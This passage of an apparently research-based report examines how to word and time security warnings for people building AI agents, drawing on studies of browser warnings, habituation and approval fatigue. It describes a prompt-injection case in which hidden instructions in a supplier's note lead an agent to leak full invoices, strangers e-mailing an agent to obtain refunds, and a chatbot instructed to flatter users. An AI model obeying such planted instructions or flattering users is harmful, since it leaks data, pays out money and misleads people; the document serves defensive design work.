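The redesign also did little to improve comprehension, which the team had wanted even more than adherence. They tested the text of several browsers' warnings in short surveys and collected 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking e-mail. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the e-mail, and the only other option was that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 37.7% with the old text.

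Felt and colleagues also asked people what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same share as with the old text. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. The researchers suspect that the usual advice is contradictory, because a short warning without technical terms has little room to be specific.

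### Obeying a warning without understanding it

A browser warning can protect people who misunderstand it because leaving the page is the safe action for everyone. Two people in the phishing experiment repeatedly closed the warning window because they thought the shopping site was broken. They didn't give away their passwords, even though they never read the warning.

The shop owner has no equivalent way to avoid the risk. An owner who clicks a large blue "Require sign-in" button still leaves the refund tool open to anyone who e-mails the shop. To choose a better fix, the owner has to understand that strangers can reach a tool that pays out money. Understanding this would also help next month, when the owner connects a tool for issuing gift vouchers.

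People can understand a warning and still do nothing differently. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In a preregistered experiment, whose plan was published in advance, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

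Participants saw either no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with people even when they were wrong. The third also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's moral trustworthiness, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. But participants remained about as sure that they had been right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. Their belief that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance, but the estimates allow for a reduction of up to 0.2, so a small benefit is possible.

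These labels described a general tendency, so people had to work out which of the chatbot's sentences were flattery, and they didn't tell people what to do about it. The warning "AI agents can make mistakes" would have the same defects on a report card. An effective warning about refunds should be easier to write, because it can point to a particular setting that the owner can change. The owner also has less pride at stake than someone who has just been told they were right in an argument.

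### Approval screens that state the consequence

Some of the best evidence on wording for agents comes from a November 2026 study of approval screens, where a person allows or refuses an agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a problem much like the bicycle shop's. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

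The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

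| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The differences in comprehension and in legitimate approvals are also too uncertain to rely on.

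The study differs from ordinary use in ways that probably made every screen look more effective than it would be in practice. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Real agents rarely reach that rate, and people who seldom see an unsafe request may stop looking for one. The study also assumed that the consequences shown on screen were correct, but the software that would have to work them out detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A confident summary that leaves out the important step could be worse than a log, because the reader has less reason to check.

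People approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests even when they were shown the consequence. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the fourth screen had no advantage over the log, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 on each. For a long chain, Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. The shop's chain is short enough to fit in a sentence: a stranger writes something, and the agent reads it and pays from the owner's account.

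### Rewriting "Authentication: none"

A scan of the shop's agent might report "Authentication: none", which is accurate and brief but leaves the owner to work out who could do what. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three barriers in security advice for people like this owner. Jargon hides the risk, the advice doesn't explain what to do about it, and people may lack the skills to carry out the steps.

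A better warning would name the person who could cause harm, the harm itself, the conditions that make it possible and the next step:

> **Strangers could take money from your shop**
>
> Anyone who opens your chat link or e-mails your shop can ask this agent for a refund. It can pay any amount from your account without checking with you.
>
> **[Approve refunds myself]**
>
> Customers can still chat without signing in. Each refund will wait for your approval.
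>
> Other ways to fix this · Publish without this change

The warning mentions e-mail as well as the chat link because an owner who was told only about the link might take it down and think the problem was solved. "It can pay any amount" describes the agent's permissions, which a scan can confirm. Changing this to "It will pay anyone who asks" would make it a prediction about the language model, and a single refusal during testing could make the owner doubt the whole warning.

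The two sentences under the button explain what will happen to the shop's customers. People need this as much as plain words. In *I'm trying not to get hacked*, Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities respond to everyday security notices. When participants were unsure what a choice would do, they hesitated, avoided it, experimented or asked for help. Both technical and non-technical words confused them, so replacing jargon was not enough. The sample is small and specific, but a shop owner who fears losing customers could easily hesitate for the same reason.

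Plain language can make people more cautious. In *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), 34 people with limited literacy rated their confidence in installing a financial app, first from its ordinary store page and then after hearing a simple summary in Urdu. At first, 88% of the men and 73% of the women were confident; after the summary, 86% of the men and 42% of the women were cautious. Pictures of the risks made the men slightly more cautious still. Nobody had to install or refuse the app, so the result resembles the extra awareness in the chatbot studies more than a change in behaviour.

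*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) summarises Microsoft's own rules for security warnings, which go by the acronym NEAT: necessary, explained, actionable and tested. A warning should interrupt people only when they have to be involved and can realistically use the information to make a better choice. Copilot Studio's reminder about the author's credentials doesn't meet the second condition, because the shop's agent can't use any others.

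The rewritten warning requires a scan that checks the inbox, the refund tool and its safeguards together. If a scan can check only the sign-in setting, the warning should be narrower: "Anyone with the link can use this agent. We could not check whether it can spend your money."

An owner who chooses "Approve refunds myself" must also then decide on each refund. A prompt that reads "Approve refund for order 4417?" would resemble the weakest screen in the approval study. A more useful prompt would read "Someone e-mailed to request a £240 refund for order 4417. Their e-mail address does not match the one on the order." A cap on refunds would limit the loss if the owner still approved a bad one.

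### When to show the warning

The same warning could appear when the owner changes a setting, when they publish the agent, or in a later e-mail. None of these studies compares all three for people who build agents, but each has fairly clear strengths.

It is better to show a warning when the owner makes the change that completes a dangerous combination of settings, whichever setting that is. If the owner selects "No authentication" on Monday and connects a payment service that can issue refunds on Thursday, the warning should appear on Thursday, beside the payment service. On Monday, the owner could see the cause and reverse it in a second, but a warning about stolen money would be false because the agent could not yet issue refunds, and the owner would learn little from a vague warning about security.

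Publication is the best time to interrupt the owner with a warning about a severe flaw, because the platform can examine the whole agent and nobody outside has had a chance to exploit it. The owner is also most eager to finish then, so a list of twelve minor findings would distract from the severe one about refunds. The card can keep the minor findings on a page that the owner can open at any time. Copilot Studio already warns both when the owner changes the setting and at publication. This makes sense if the second warning adds what the platform has learned since the first, but repeating the same text mainly trains the owner to dismiss it.

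A warning sent by e-mail arrives when the agent is already live and the owner is doing something else. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues found that what people were doing affected how they interpreted a notice, and they classify a login alert that arrives among other e-mails as an intrusion. Korka and colleagues likewise favour placing notices inside the product where people make the decision.

E-mailed warnings also pose a security problem, because a fraudster could send the same kind of urgent message about a shop's refunds. In the phishing experiment, Egelman and colleagues asked 25 people where the fake messages had come from, and only three realised that the sender had no connection with Amazon or eBay. A genuine warning should therefore ask the owner to open the building tool in the usual way, and should not link to a sign-in page. It should also go to the owner's personal address, because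 the agent reads the shop's inbox and might try to answer it.

E-mail is still necessary for problems that appear after an agent is published. A payment service might allow an existing connection to do something new, or researchers might discover a flaw in a tool the agent uses. The owner may not open the building tool again for months, so a warning shown only there could come too late.

### Builders with a good reason to continue

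Opinionated design pushes everyone toward the same choice, including people for whom the warning is wrong. Some of the Chrome users who turned back may have abandoned a safe site. Chrome's figures don't show how often this happened, because the browser did not identify which warnings reflected real attacks.

Whether a stronger warning design is worthwhile depends largely on the scan's accuracy. Suppose a platform warns 1,000 builders, and a stronger design raises adherence from 37% to 62%, as one did in Chrome. Another 250 builders then follow the advice. If 10% of the warnings are false, and builders respond to true and false warnings alike, 225 of the 250 had a real flaw and 25 did not. If 40% are false, as with the better scan in the earlier invented example, 150 had a real flaw and 100 did not. Strong design therefore suits flaws that the platform can confirm from stored settings, while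 a milder design suits possible flaws flagged by a language model.

The harm to those 100 builders depends on what the prominent button does. If it closes the chat to anyone without an account, a shop with harmless settings loses customers. If it requires the owner to approve refunds, the owner loses a few minutes a day. A designer can remove much of the conflict by recommending a fix that keeps the feature the builder wanted.

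The way to continue should also be easy to find. Felt and colleagues worried that some people would miss Chrome's "Advanced" link and think they were stuck, or switch to another browser. They found no complaints on Chrome's help pages from people who could not find the link, though people who gave up quietly would not have complained. They advise other designers to consider less aggressive versions that keep the option visible. In the 2014 experiment, hiding the final button behind one extra click stopped only 2% of the people who had already started to continue, which gives some support to this advice.

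A builder who continues despite a warning may have information that the scan lacked. For example, the payment service might already block refunds above £50. The card could include a field for the builder's reason, with "My payment service limits refunds" as one option. The platform could then check the limit if it has access, or record the builder's answer as unconfirmed. The answers would also help identify which warnings are most often wrong.

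## What repetition does to attention

A builder who edits an agent every few days may see the same warning dozens of times in a year. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and this happens whether or not the warning is right. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual explanation, which is that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If they match, people rely on the model and look less closely. Time without seeing the warning weakens the model and restores some attention. Changing the warning's appearance can also restore attention.

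The shop owner may also make the same click because they have learned from earlier false alarms not to trust the scan, or because they read the warning, believed it and decided that the feature is worth the risk.

| Why the owner clicks past the warning | What would help |
|---|---|
| Habituation: the box looks familiar, so the owner barely reads it | Fewer showings, a rest, a different appearance |
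| Learned distrust: earlier warnings were wrong | A more accurate scan |
| A considered decision: the benefit seems worth the risk | A repair that keeps the feature |

A click-through rate can't distinguish people who distrust a warning from people who no longer see it. How quickly they dismiss it isn't a reliable clue either, because both groups may be equally fast.

### Five days in a brain scanner

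Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days and looked at 260 images a day. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between showings. The researchers varied these by adding a warning symbol, turning the background red, or making the box jiggle or grow.

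An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell as a warning reappeared during the day. Both measures recovered only partly overnight. For polymorphic warnings, fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the week, but they didn't recover any better overnight.

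The four changes came from earlier work by much the same team. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, scanned 25 people to find the variations that held attention best, then tested those variations on 80 people's own computers. Mouse movements, which the team used as a sign of attention, again showed less habituation to the changing warnings.

Repetition weakens people's response even to alarming messages. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but their responses to both weakened at a similar rate.

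Participants in the scanner saw 160 warnings in half an hour, far more than people see in everyday use, and they had no chance to install a dangerous app. These studies measured attention, so they do not show whether people who look at warnings less also behave less safely.

### Three weeks of app warnings

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues tested students' behaviour on their own Android phones. The researchers built an app store and told the students that it belonged to somebody else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, the store showed a warning listing what the app would be able to do.

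Most of the permissions were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time and selling the user's browsing data. The students were told to refuse any app that requested one of these four, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before they started.

The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a dangerous permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while the other 47 saw a polymorphic warning with 16 variants that the store rotated in sets of four.

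Both groups began by refusing 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, students with the fixed design refused 55% and those with the polymorphic design refused 76%. Jargon can't explain the fall, because "Delete your photos" is plain language.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each student's decisions. For the fixed design, leaving aside the effect of rest days, it comes to

log-odds of refusing = 2.082 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen.

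Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a log-odds of *x* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Before any warnings, the model gives a log-odds of 2.082, or a probability of 89%. After 15 days at 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 warnings, the log-odds fall to 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, or roughly 54%. With the polymorphic design, the log-odds fall by only 0.012 per warning, which gives about 77% after the same number of warnings if both groups start at the same probability.

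A single warning lowers the odds of refusing by less than 3%, so a designer who watches a few people use a card for an afternoon would miss the effect, but 26 warnings halve the odds. After a day or more without warnings, the log-odds of refusing were 0.787 higher, enough to offset about 29 warnings. That estimate is rough, and the true increase could be close to zero or twice as large.

Accepting a dangerous app did no student any harm, so some may have stopped trusting the warnings rather than become habituated to them. Vance and colleagues reply that the polymorphic group suffered no harm either, yet its adherence fell much less. This is a convincing answer for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but it doesn't account for the 11 points that the polymorphic group lost. That drop could reflect distrust, boredom with a three-week assignment or habituation that the changing design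 failed to prevent.

Real losses seem to reduce habituation to warnings but not eliminate it. In *Replication*, an online study with 1,236 participants, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) paid people a small bonus for clicking through harmless dialogs and took away the whole bonus when they clicked through a dangerous one. Everyone received the full amount in the end. People made fewer mistakes with money at stake, but habituation still affected their answers. A first loss increased attention only slightly and briefly. An owner who has lost £200 to a forged memo will probably read the next few warnings closely, but may not read the next fifty that way.

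### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

The shop owner may start to ignore safety warnings before seeing one. Building tools constantly show small boxes with messages such as "Changes saved" and "Connection added", and the owner learns to close them. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that habit carries over to a security warning that looks similar.

In one experiment, 600 people sorted web images of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each image, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Once, after either the first or the fifteenth image, a browser message with security implications appeared instead. Of the four possible messages, the requests for the user's location and to install a browser add-on looked much like the score box, while the messages about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros looked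 different.

The model's estimates imply that about 25% of people clicked through the location request when it came first and 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. For the add-on request, the figures are about 25% and 39%. The researchers found no significant rise for the two messages that looked different.

To test whether tiredness was the explanation, some people were shown a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. They responded to it about equally fast in both positions, which suggests that 14 score boxes had not tired them. They may still have become quicker with practice.

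The evidence that a different look prevents carry-over is weaker than the evidence that carry-over happens. Each version of the experiment had only about 60 people, and so few clicked through the message about saving a program that the experiment could have missed a real increase. People also answered that message somewhat faster after the score boxes. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report three further experiments, two of them in the field, in a second paper called *The Fog of Warnings*. They conclude that either a distinct appearance or a distinct way of responding reduces carry-over.

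This is a problem for any platform with a consistent house style. If a box saying "All checks passed" looks like the box saying "Strangers could take money from your shop", the owner practises closing the warning every time the checks pass. Clean results should therefore stay on the card, where the owner can look them up, and not appear in a box that needs a click.

### Designs that force people to read

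Some designs make it hard to continue without looking at the important words. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several on a fake installation message that sometimes named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". One revealed the publisher's name gradually over four seconds and kept the install button disabled until the full name appeared. Another required people to move the mouse across the name, and a third made them type it. The designs slowed only the risky choice, so anyone could close the box at once. The better ones cut the share of people who went ahead with the installation by up to half.

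The researchers then tested the designs on people who had already answered the same box many times. They replaced a line of irrelevant text with an important instruction. People who saw a design that delayed them were two to three times as likely to respond to the change as people who saw an ordinary box.

Everyone in that test had seen the box many times, so the test couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups with little exposure. With an ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third after more repetition. Some of the attention-getting designs also lost their effect, but the two that made people type the text or move the mouse across it showed no decline.

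Typing slowed participants down, and Busse and colleagues note in their summary of the research that participants did not get faster with practice. Moving the mouse across the text took less time. Responding to these repeated boxes was the participants' main task for a few minutes, so the results could be weaker for an owner who is thinking about something else.

The results help explain why a second click did so little in Chrome. Clicking twice takes no more reading than clicking once. For the refund flaw, a platform could adapt the typing design by asking the owner to enter the largest refund the agent may pay without approval, rather than to retype "I understand the risks," which would take as long and change nothing. The owner has to think about the danger to answer, and the platform uses the answer as the agent's limit.

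### Approval fatigue with agents

The repeated messages that people see when working with AI agents are mostly requests for permission to run a command or change a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or were open to attacks that could make them do so. Problems with user review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the 80, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything in the script.

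These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people post when they lose files, not when a prompt helps them avoid it. Turning prompts off may also be a considered decision. Zhong and colleagues write that leaving them on can mean hundreds of prompts in one session, and an agent that stops that often is barely worth using.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, and people may not notice, or admit, how little they read.

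Attention had not disappeared altogether, since 76.6% of respondents in the same survey said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This rate could reflect fatigue, but a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

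Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If a platform offered to stop asking for approval after the owner had approved twenty refunds, it might be automating the owner's inattention. Writing standing rules in advance is not an easy fix, because in an experiment they cite with 113 people, such rules blocked less overreach than approval prompts did.

Both studies are about people who work with code. A shop owner would see fewer requests than a programmer but would be less likely to work out what an unclear one means.

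The fix recommended for the bicycle shop could itself cause fatigue. If the owner chooses "Approve refunds myself" and customers request five refunds a day, the owner will see prompts about as often as the students saw app warnings. Unlike most file changes, a refund is hard to undo once the money has left, so the agent has to wait for approval. But it doesn't have to ask about each refund separately.

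Zhong and colleagues built a filing system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it needed fewer interactions with the user and succeeded as often as before. The shop could hold refunds until the evening and show them in one list, with unusual requests at the top. The owner would open one list a day instead of answering five prompts, although a long list of ordinary refunds could be just as easy to approve without reading.

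### A budget for interruptions

No study gives a safe number of interruptions for a report card, but the model from the app experiment provides a rough estimate. In that model, 26 warnings lower the chance of a safe response from 89% to 80%. A platform that accepts that drop over a year can interrupt each builder about once a fortnight.

Careless design can use up that allowance in days. Suppose the owner publishes the shop's agent ten times while getting it ready, without fixing any problems. Each time, the scan reports five findings, which have two causes. Three findings arise because the agent uses the owner's login for the mailbox, the order database and the payment service. The other two arise because strangers can request refunds through the chat link and by e-mail.

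| When the card interrupts | Boxes over ten publications | Modelled chance of a safe response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For every finding, every time | 50 | 68% |
| For every cause, every time | 20 | 82% |
| For every cause, once | 2 | 88% |

The last column applies the students' results to a different task, so it is not a forecast. It does show that the timing of a warning can matter more than its appearance.

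Findings belong together if one repair would remove them all. A separate account with narrow permissions would fix all three findings about the login, so the card should list them as one item. The three connections should still appear underneath, because the owner might change the login for two and forget the third. Grouping by severity or by settings page would be easier for the platform, but the owner would have to work out that the three warnings had the same solution.

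When the owner publishes the agent, the card should interrupt them for at most one item, the cause that could do the most damage, and leave the rest on the card's own page. If the owner leaves a severe flaw in place, the card should interrupt again when a change makes the flaw more dangerous, such as adding a tool that issues gift vouchers. It could also repeat the warning after a few weeks, when the owner should be somewhat more likely to notice it again.

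Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest a way to decide which warnings should interrupt the user. Some warnings are unnecessary because a better-built system could remove the danger. Others are unavoidable because people differ in the risks they want to take or because the user has information that the system lacks. The refund limit warning is unavoidable because only the owner knows what a normal refund is. But if the payment service already enforces a limit and the platform can confirm it, the card does not need a question about it. The card should also leave out new greetings, minor findings and risks that the owner cannot reduce.

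Good timing can make each warning more effective. Researchers including Jenkins and Vance found that people pay the most attention to security messages between tasks, such as while waiting for a page to load, according to Security Magazine. A scan before publication creates such a pause. After pressing the publish button, the owner has nothing to do for 10 or 15 seconds, so the result can appear where they are already looking.

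### Changing the look of a false warning

Students who saw a polymorphic warning, whose design changes, kept refusing dangerous apps. But in that experiment, refusing a dangerous permission was always the right answer, so the results give no reason to expect a changing design to help when many warnings are wrong.

Higher adherence would also lead more builders to change agents that have no flaw, as in the earlier example of a stronger design. Those builders may read the warning closely enough to discover it was wrong, so the new design could make them distrust warnings sooner. The platform would do better to keep a finding that is often wrong out of the interrupting box until the scan can confirm it.

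Changing a warning's appearance has drawbacks even when the warning is accurate. An owner who has learned what the genuine warning looks like may distrust a version that jiggles on a red background, or may fail to recognise a fake. This matters less for a list of refunds that the owner opens every day. Varying the order of the list and highlighting unusual items could keep the owner's attention on the content.

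A card that appears once a month may not need a changing design. At that rate, the students' model would predict a fall from 89% to 85% in a year, compared with a fall to 54% in about 14 weeks for a card shown every working day. The actual monthly fall could be smaller, because the students had at most a weekend to recover between warnings, or larger, because the owner closes other boxes all month and some of that habit could carry over. An owner who sees the card so rarely may also forget what it means, so each one has to explain the danger from the beginning.

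None of the experiments ran long enough to show how repeated warnings affect builders' attention, but a platform could find out from its own records. It could compare how builders respond to their first, fifth and twentieth warnings, separately for those who see one a week and those who see one a month. It should count only warnings that experts have confirmed, because otherwise a drop in response caused by false alarms would look like habituation.

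## From a recommended fix to a fixed agent

An agent is still unsafe after its builder has noticed, understood and believed a warning. The builder has to change something, the change has to remove the flaw, and the agent has to keep doing its job. Published figures usually cover only one of these steps, so a high figure may include people who pressed a button without removing the flaw.

### Four ways to count a fix

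Suppose a platform finds 1,000 agents that pay refunds to strangers, and recommends a fix to each builder. It can count how many builders open the fix, how many apply it, how many agents pass a new check for the flaw, and how many pass that check and still do their job. The table shows invented results for two designs. In one, a "Fix now" button changes the settings immediately. In the other, the builder answers a question on the card about how refunds normally work, then sees what will change before applying the fix.

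| | "Fix now" button | Question and preview |
|---|---|---|
| Builder opens the fix | 900 | 700 |
| Builder applies it | 850 | 450 |
| Flaw gone on re-check | 500 | 420 |
| Flaw gone and agent still does its job | 250 | 380 |

The button looks better on the first three counts. The platform could also truthfully announce that 94% of the builders who opened the fix applied it, but that figure is nearly irrelevant to safety. On 350 agents the button did something useless, such as closing the chat link when strangers could still e-mail the agent. Half of the agents it did repair can no longer do something their builders need, which gives those builders a good reason to undo the change.

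The fix rate is the share of reported problems that a new check confirms as repaired. It is 50% for the button and 42% for the preview. The fix rate is a much better measure than clicks, but a platform that used it alone would choose the button, which is the worse design. The platform also has to test how well the agent does its ordinary work, and repeat both checks a few weeks later in case the builder has gone back to the old settings.

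### Automated updates in software

For years, programmers have used tools that offer ready-made repairs. Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people wrote, and somebody has to update a package when a newer version fixes a flaw. A bot can prepare the update and submit it as a pull request, a proposed edit that a programmer either merges into the project or closes.

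Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017), in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Some used Greenkeeper, a bot that proposes updates, some displayed a badge that turned red when a dependency was out of date, and 1,273 used neither. Projects with the bot updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, but programmers merged only about a third of the bot's proposals. A bot that makes enough proposals can increase the number of updates even if people ignore most of them.

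Projects with the badge updated 1.4 times as often, although the badge didn't make any updates itself. It appeared on a public page where other programmers could complain about it, so some of its effect may come from social pressure that a private report card wouldn't create. The teams also chose their own tools, and those that installed a bot may already have been more diligent.

Some of the updates did not last. The projects with the bot had 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades, and a downgrade typically came two or three days after the upgrade. After subtracting the reversals, these projects were still ahead by a factor of 1.5. A platform that counts repairs on the day builders apply them would miss these reversals.

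*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022), a later study of GitHub's own update bot, Dependabot, in 1,823 projects, found programmers far more willing to merge updates. They merged 70% of routine updates. They also merged 74% of security updates in projects that had set up Dependabot's routine updates, and 76% in projects that had not done so at the time.

Much of the gap between one third and 70% probably comes from the choice of projects. The 2017 study included any suitable project that had received at least one proposal from the bot, while the study by He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten proposals. A team that closed its first fifty proposals without merging any and then removed the bot would lower the merge rate in the first study and be absent from the second. Dependabot was also a newer tool with more settings, and programmers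 may have grown used to such bots, but comparing the two studies cannot separate these causes. A no-code platform could similarly inflate its fix rate by counting only "active" builders.

### Merged updates and surviving flaws

A merge rate can also be wrong about safety in both directions. Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, in *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, followed individual flaws through the history of 978 projects. Programmers merged 57% of the 4,195 security updates on which they had made a decision. The researchers then traced what became of the 4,978 flaws behind those updates:

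- Merging the bot's update fixed 53%.
- Programmers fixed 30% by hand.
- The remaining 16% stayed in place.

About 84% of the flaws therefore disappeared, a much higher share than the merge rate. The manual repairs often took months, though, so refusing the ready-made fix left projects exposed for longer. Programmers dealt with critical flaws sooner than minor ones.

The opposite error was rarer. In 133 cases, about 6% of the merged updates, a programmer accepted the repair but the flaw remained because of a bug in Dependabot. When a project's files referred to several vulnerable versions of the same package, Dependabot sometimes replaced only one. When Mohayeji and colleagues reproduced the bug, Dependabot's alert stayed open after the merge, so a re-check would have caught the problem.

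The bicycle shop's owner could produce either error. The owner might dismiss the recommended fix but remove most of the danger by capping refunds inside the payment service. Or the owner might press the card's button and secure only one of two ways in. Checking for the flaw again regardless of what the owner clicked gives the right answer in both cases.

### Why programmers refuse a ready-made fix

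Mirhosseini and Parnin also surveyed 62 developers, whose main concerns were that an update would break something, that they could not tell what it would change, and that adapting their own code would take too much work. They worried least about finding out that an update existed. One asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" That is a sensible question, given that automatic tests failed on 24% of the bot's proposals in this study.

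Dependabot tries to answer it with a compatibility score, the percentage of other projects whose tests passed after the same update. He and colleagues found that programmers merged 30% of proposals with a score below 80%, and 84% of those with a score from 95% to just under 100%. Only 3.4% of proposals had a score, because few version changes had enough test results. Even among those, the score was only weakly related to merging.

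A no-code platform might find such a score easier to calculate, since thousands of its agents use the same few mail and payment connections. A line such as "Of 310 shops that turned on refund approval, 290 still had it on a month later" would help the owner of the bicycle shop judge how disruptive the fix would be. It would not show that the fix works, because shops may also keep a useless change if it doesn't bother anyone.

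Even correct proposals take attention to review. Of the 1,823 projects, 11.3% dropped Dependabot. Among the 27 that gave a reason, nine mentioned too many notifications and seven mentioned the bot's inability to combine related updates. About two thirds of the projects that left adopted another bot or built their own automation, so most still wanted the repairs. The complaint about combining updates supports listing findings by cause, as the shop's card would for its three connections that share one login.

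Choosing also takes effort. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied a setting that delays updates for a few days so that others can discover a malicious release first. Programmers could set separate delays for major and minor updates, but fewer than one in ten configurations included them. Nearly all had a single general delay, most often seven days. If programmers prefer one reasonable default, the shop owner probably doesn't want to choose among six kinds of refund limit.

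### Notices to website owners

Owners of small websites are more like the bicycle shop's owner than professional programmers are. Many run a site that someone else's software generates, and have little idea what is happening inside it.

In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, sent notices about 35,832 vulnerable sites and left another 8,958 as a control group. Somebody opened the report for only 5.8% of the notified sites. About 40% of the sites whose reports somebody opened were later free of the flaw. Multiplying the two gives

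0.058 × 0.40 = 0.023,

so notices could account for repairs on roughly 2% of the sites. The control group confirms how small the effect was. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Owners fixed 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites within about a month, and 23.3% of those that received no notice. Most of the repairs happened because people were updating WordPress anyway.

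The campaign had a larger effect where no ready update existed and the owner had no other way to learn of the flaw. In a smaller group of popular sites with previously unknown flaws, 12.6% of the sites that received a notice were repaired, compared with 2.2% of those that did not. That comparison is based on few sites, and one repair by an outside supplier fixed nine of them.

Without a comparison group, a platform could easily claim credit for repairs that would have happened anyway. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, by Hennig, Veit and colleagues, reviews an extreme case. Within 40 days, 90% of sites had dealt with security certificates that browsers were about to stop trusting. Sites that received no notice did about as well as notified sites, because the problem was already widely known.

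Hennig and colleagues ran their own randomised trial of notices to owners of German websites that hackers had altered to send visitors to fake shops. The redirect worked only for people who arrived through a search engine, so an owner who typed in the address saw a normal site, much as the shop owner sees a well-behaved agent during testing. The notices came from a university, a hosting company or the government's computer emergency team. Each sender used a neutral version, one about technical consequences and one about reputation.

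Eight weeks after the first notice, and after a reminder, owners had repaired 42% of the 581 notified sites. Notices from every sender led to a higher repair rate than no notice, but neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. The researchers then telephoned owners who had done nothing. Many had never noticed the e-mail or had taken it for spam, so its wording could not have persuaded them. A card inside the building tool avoids the spam filter, which is a large advantage over any of these campaigns.

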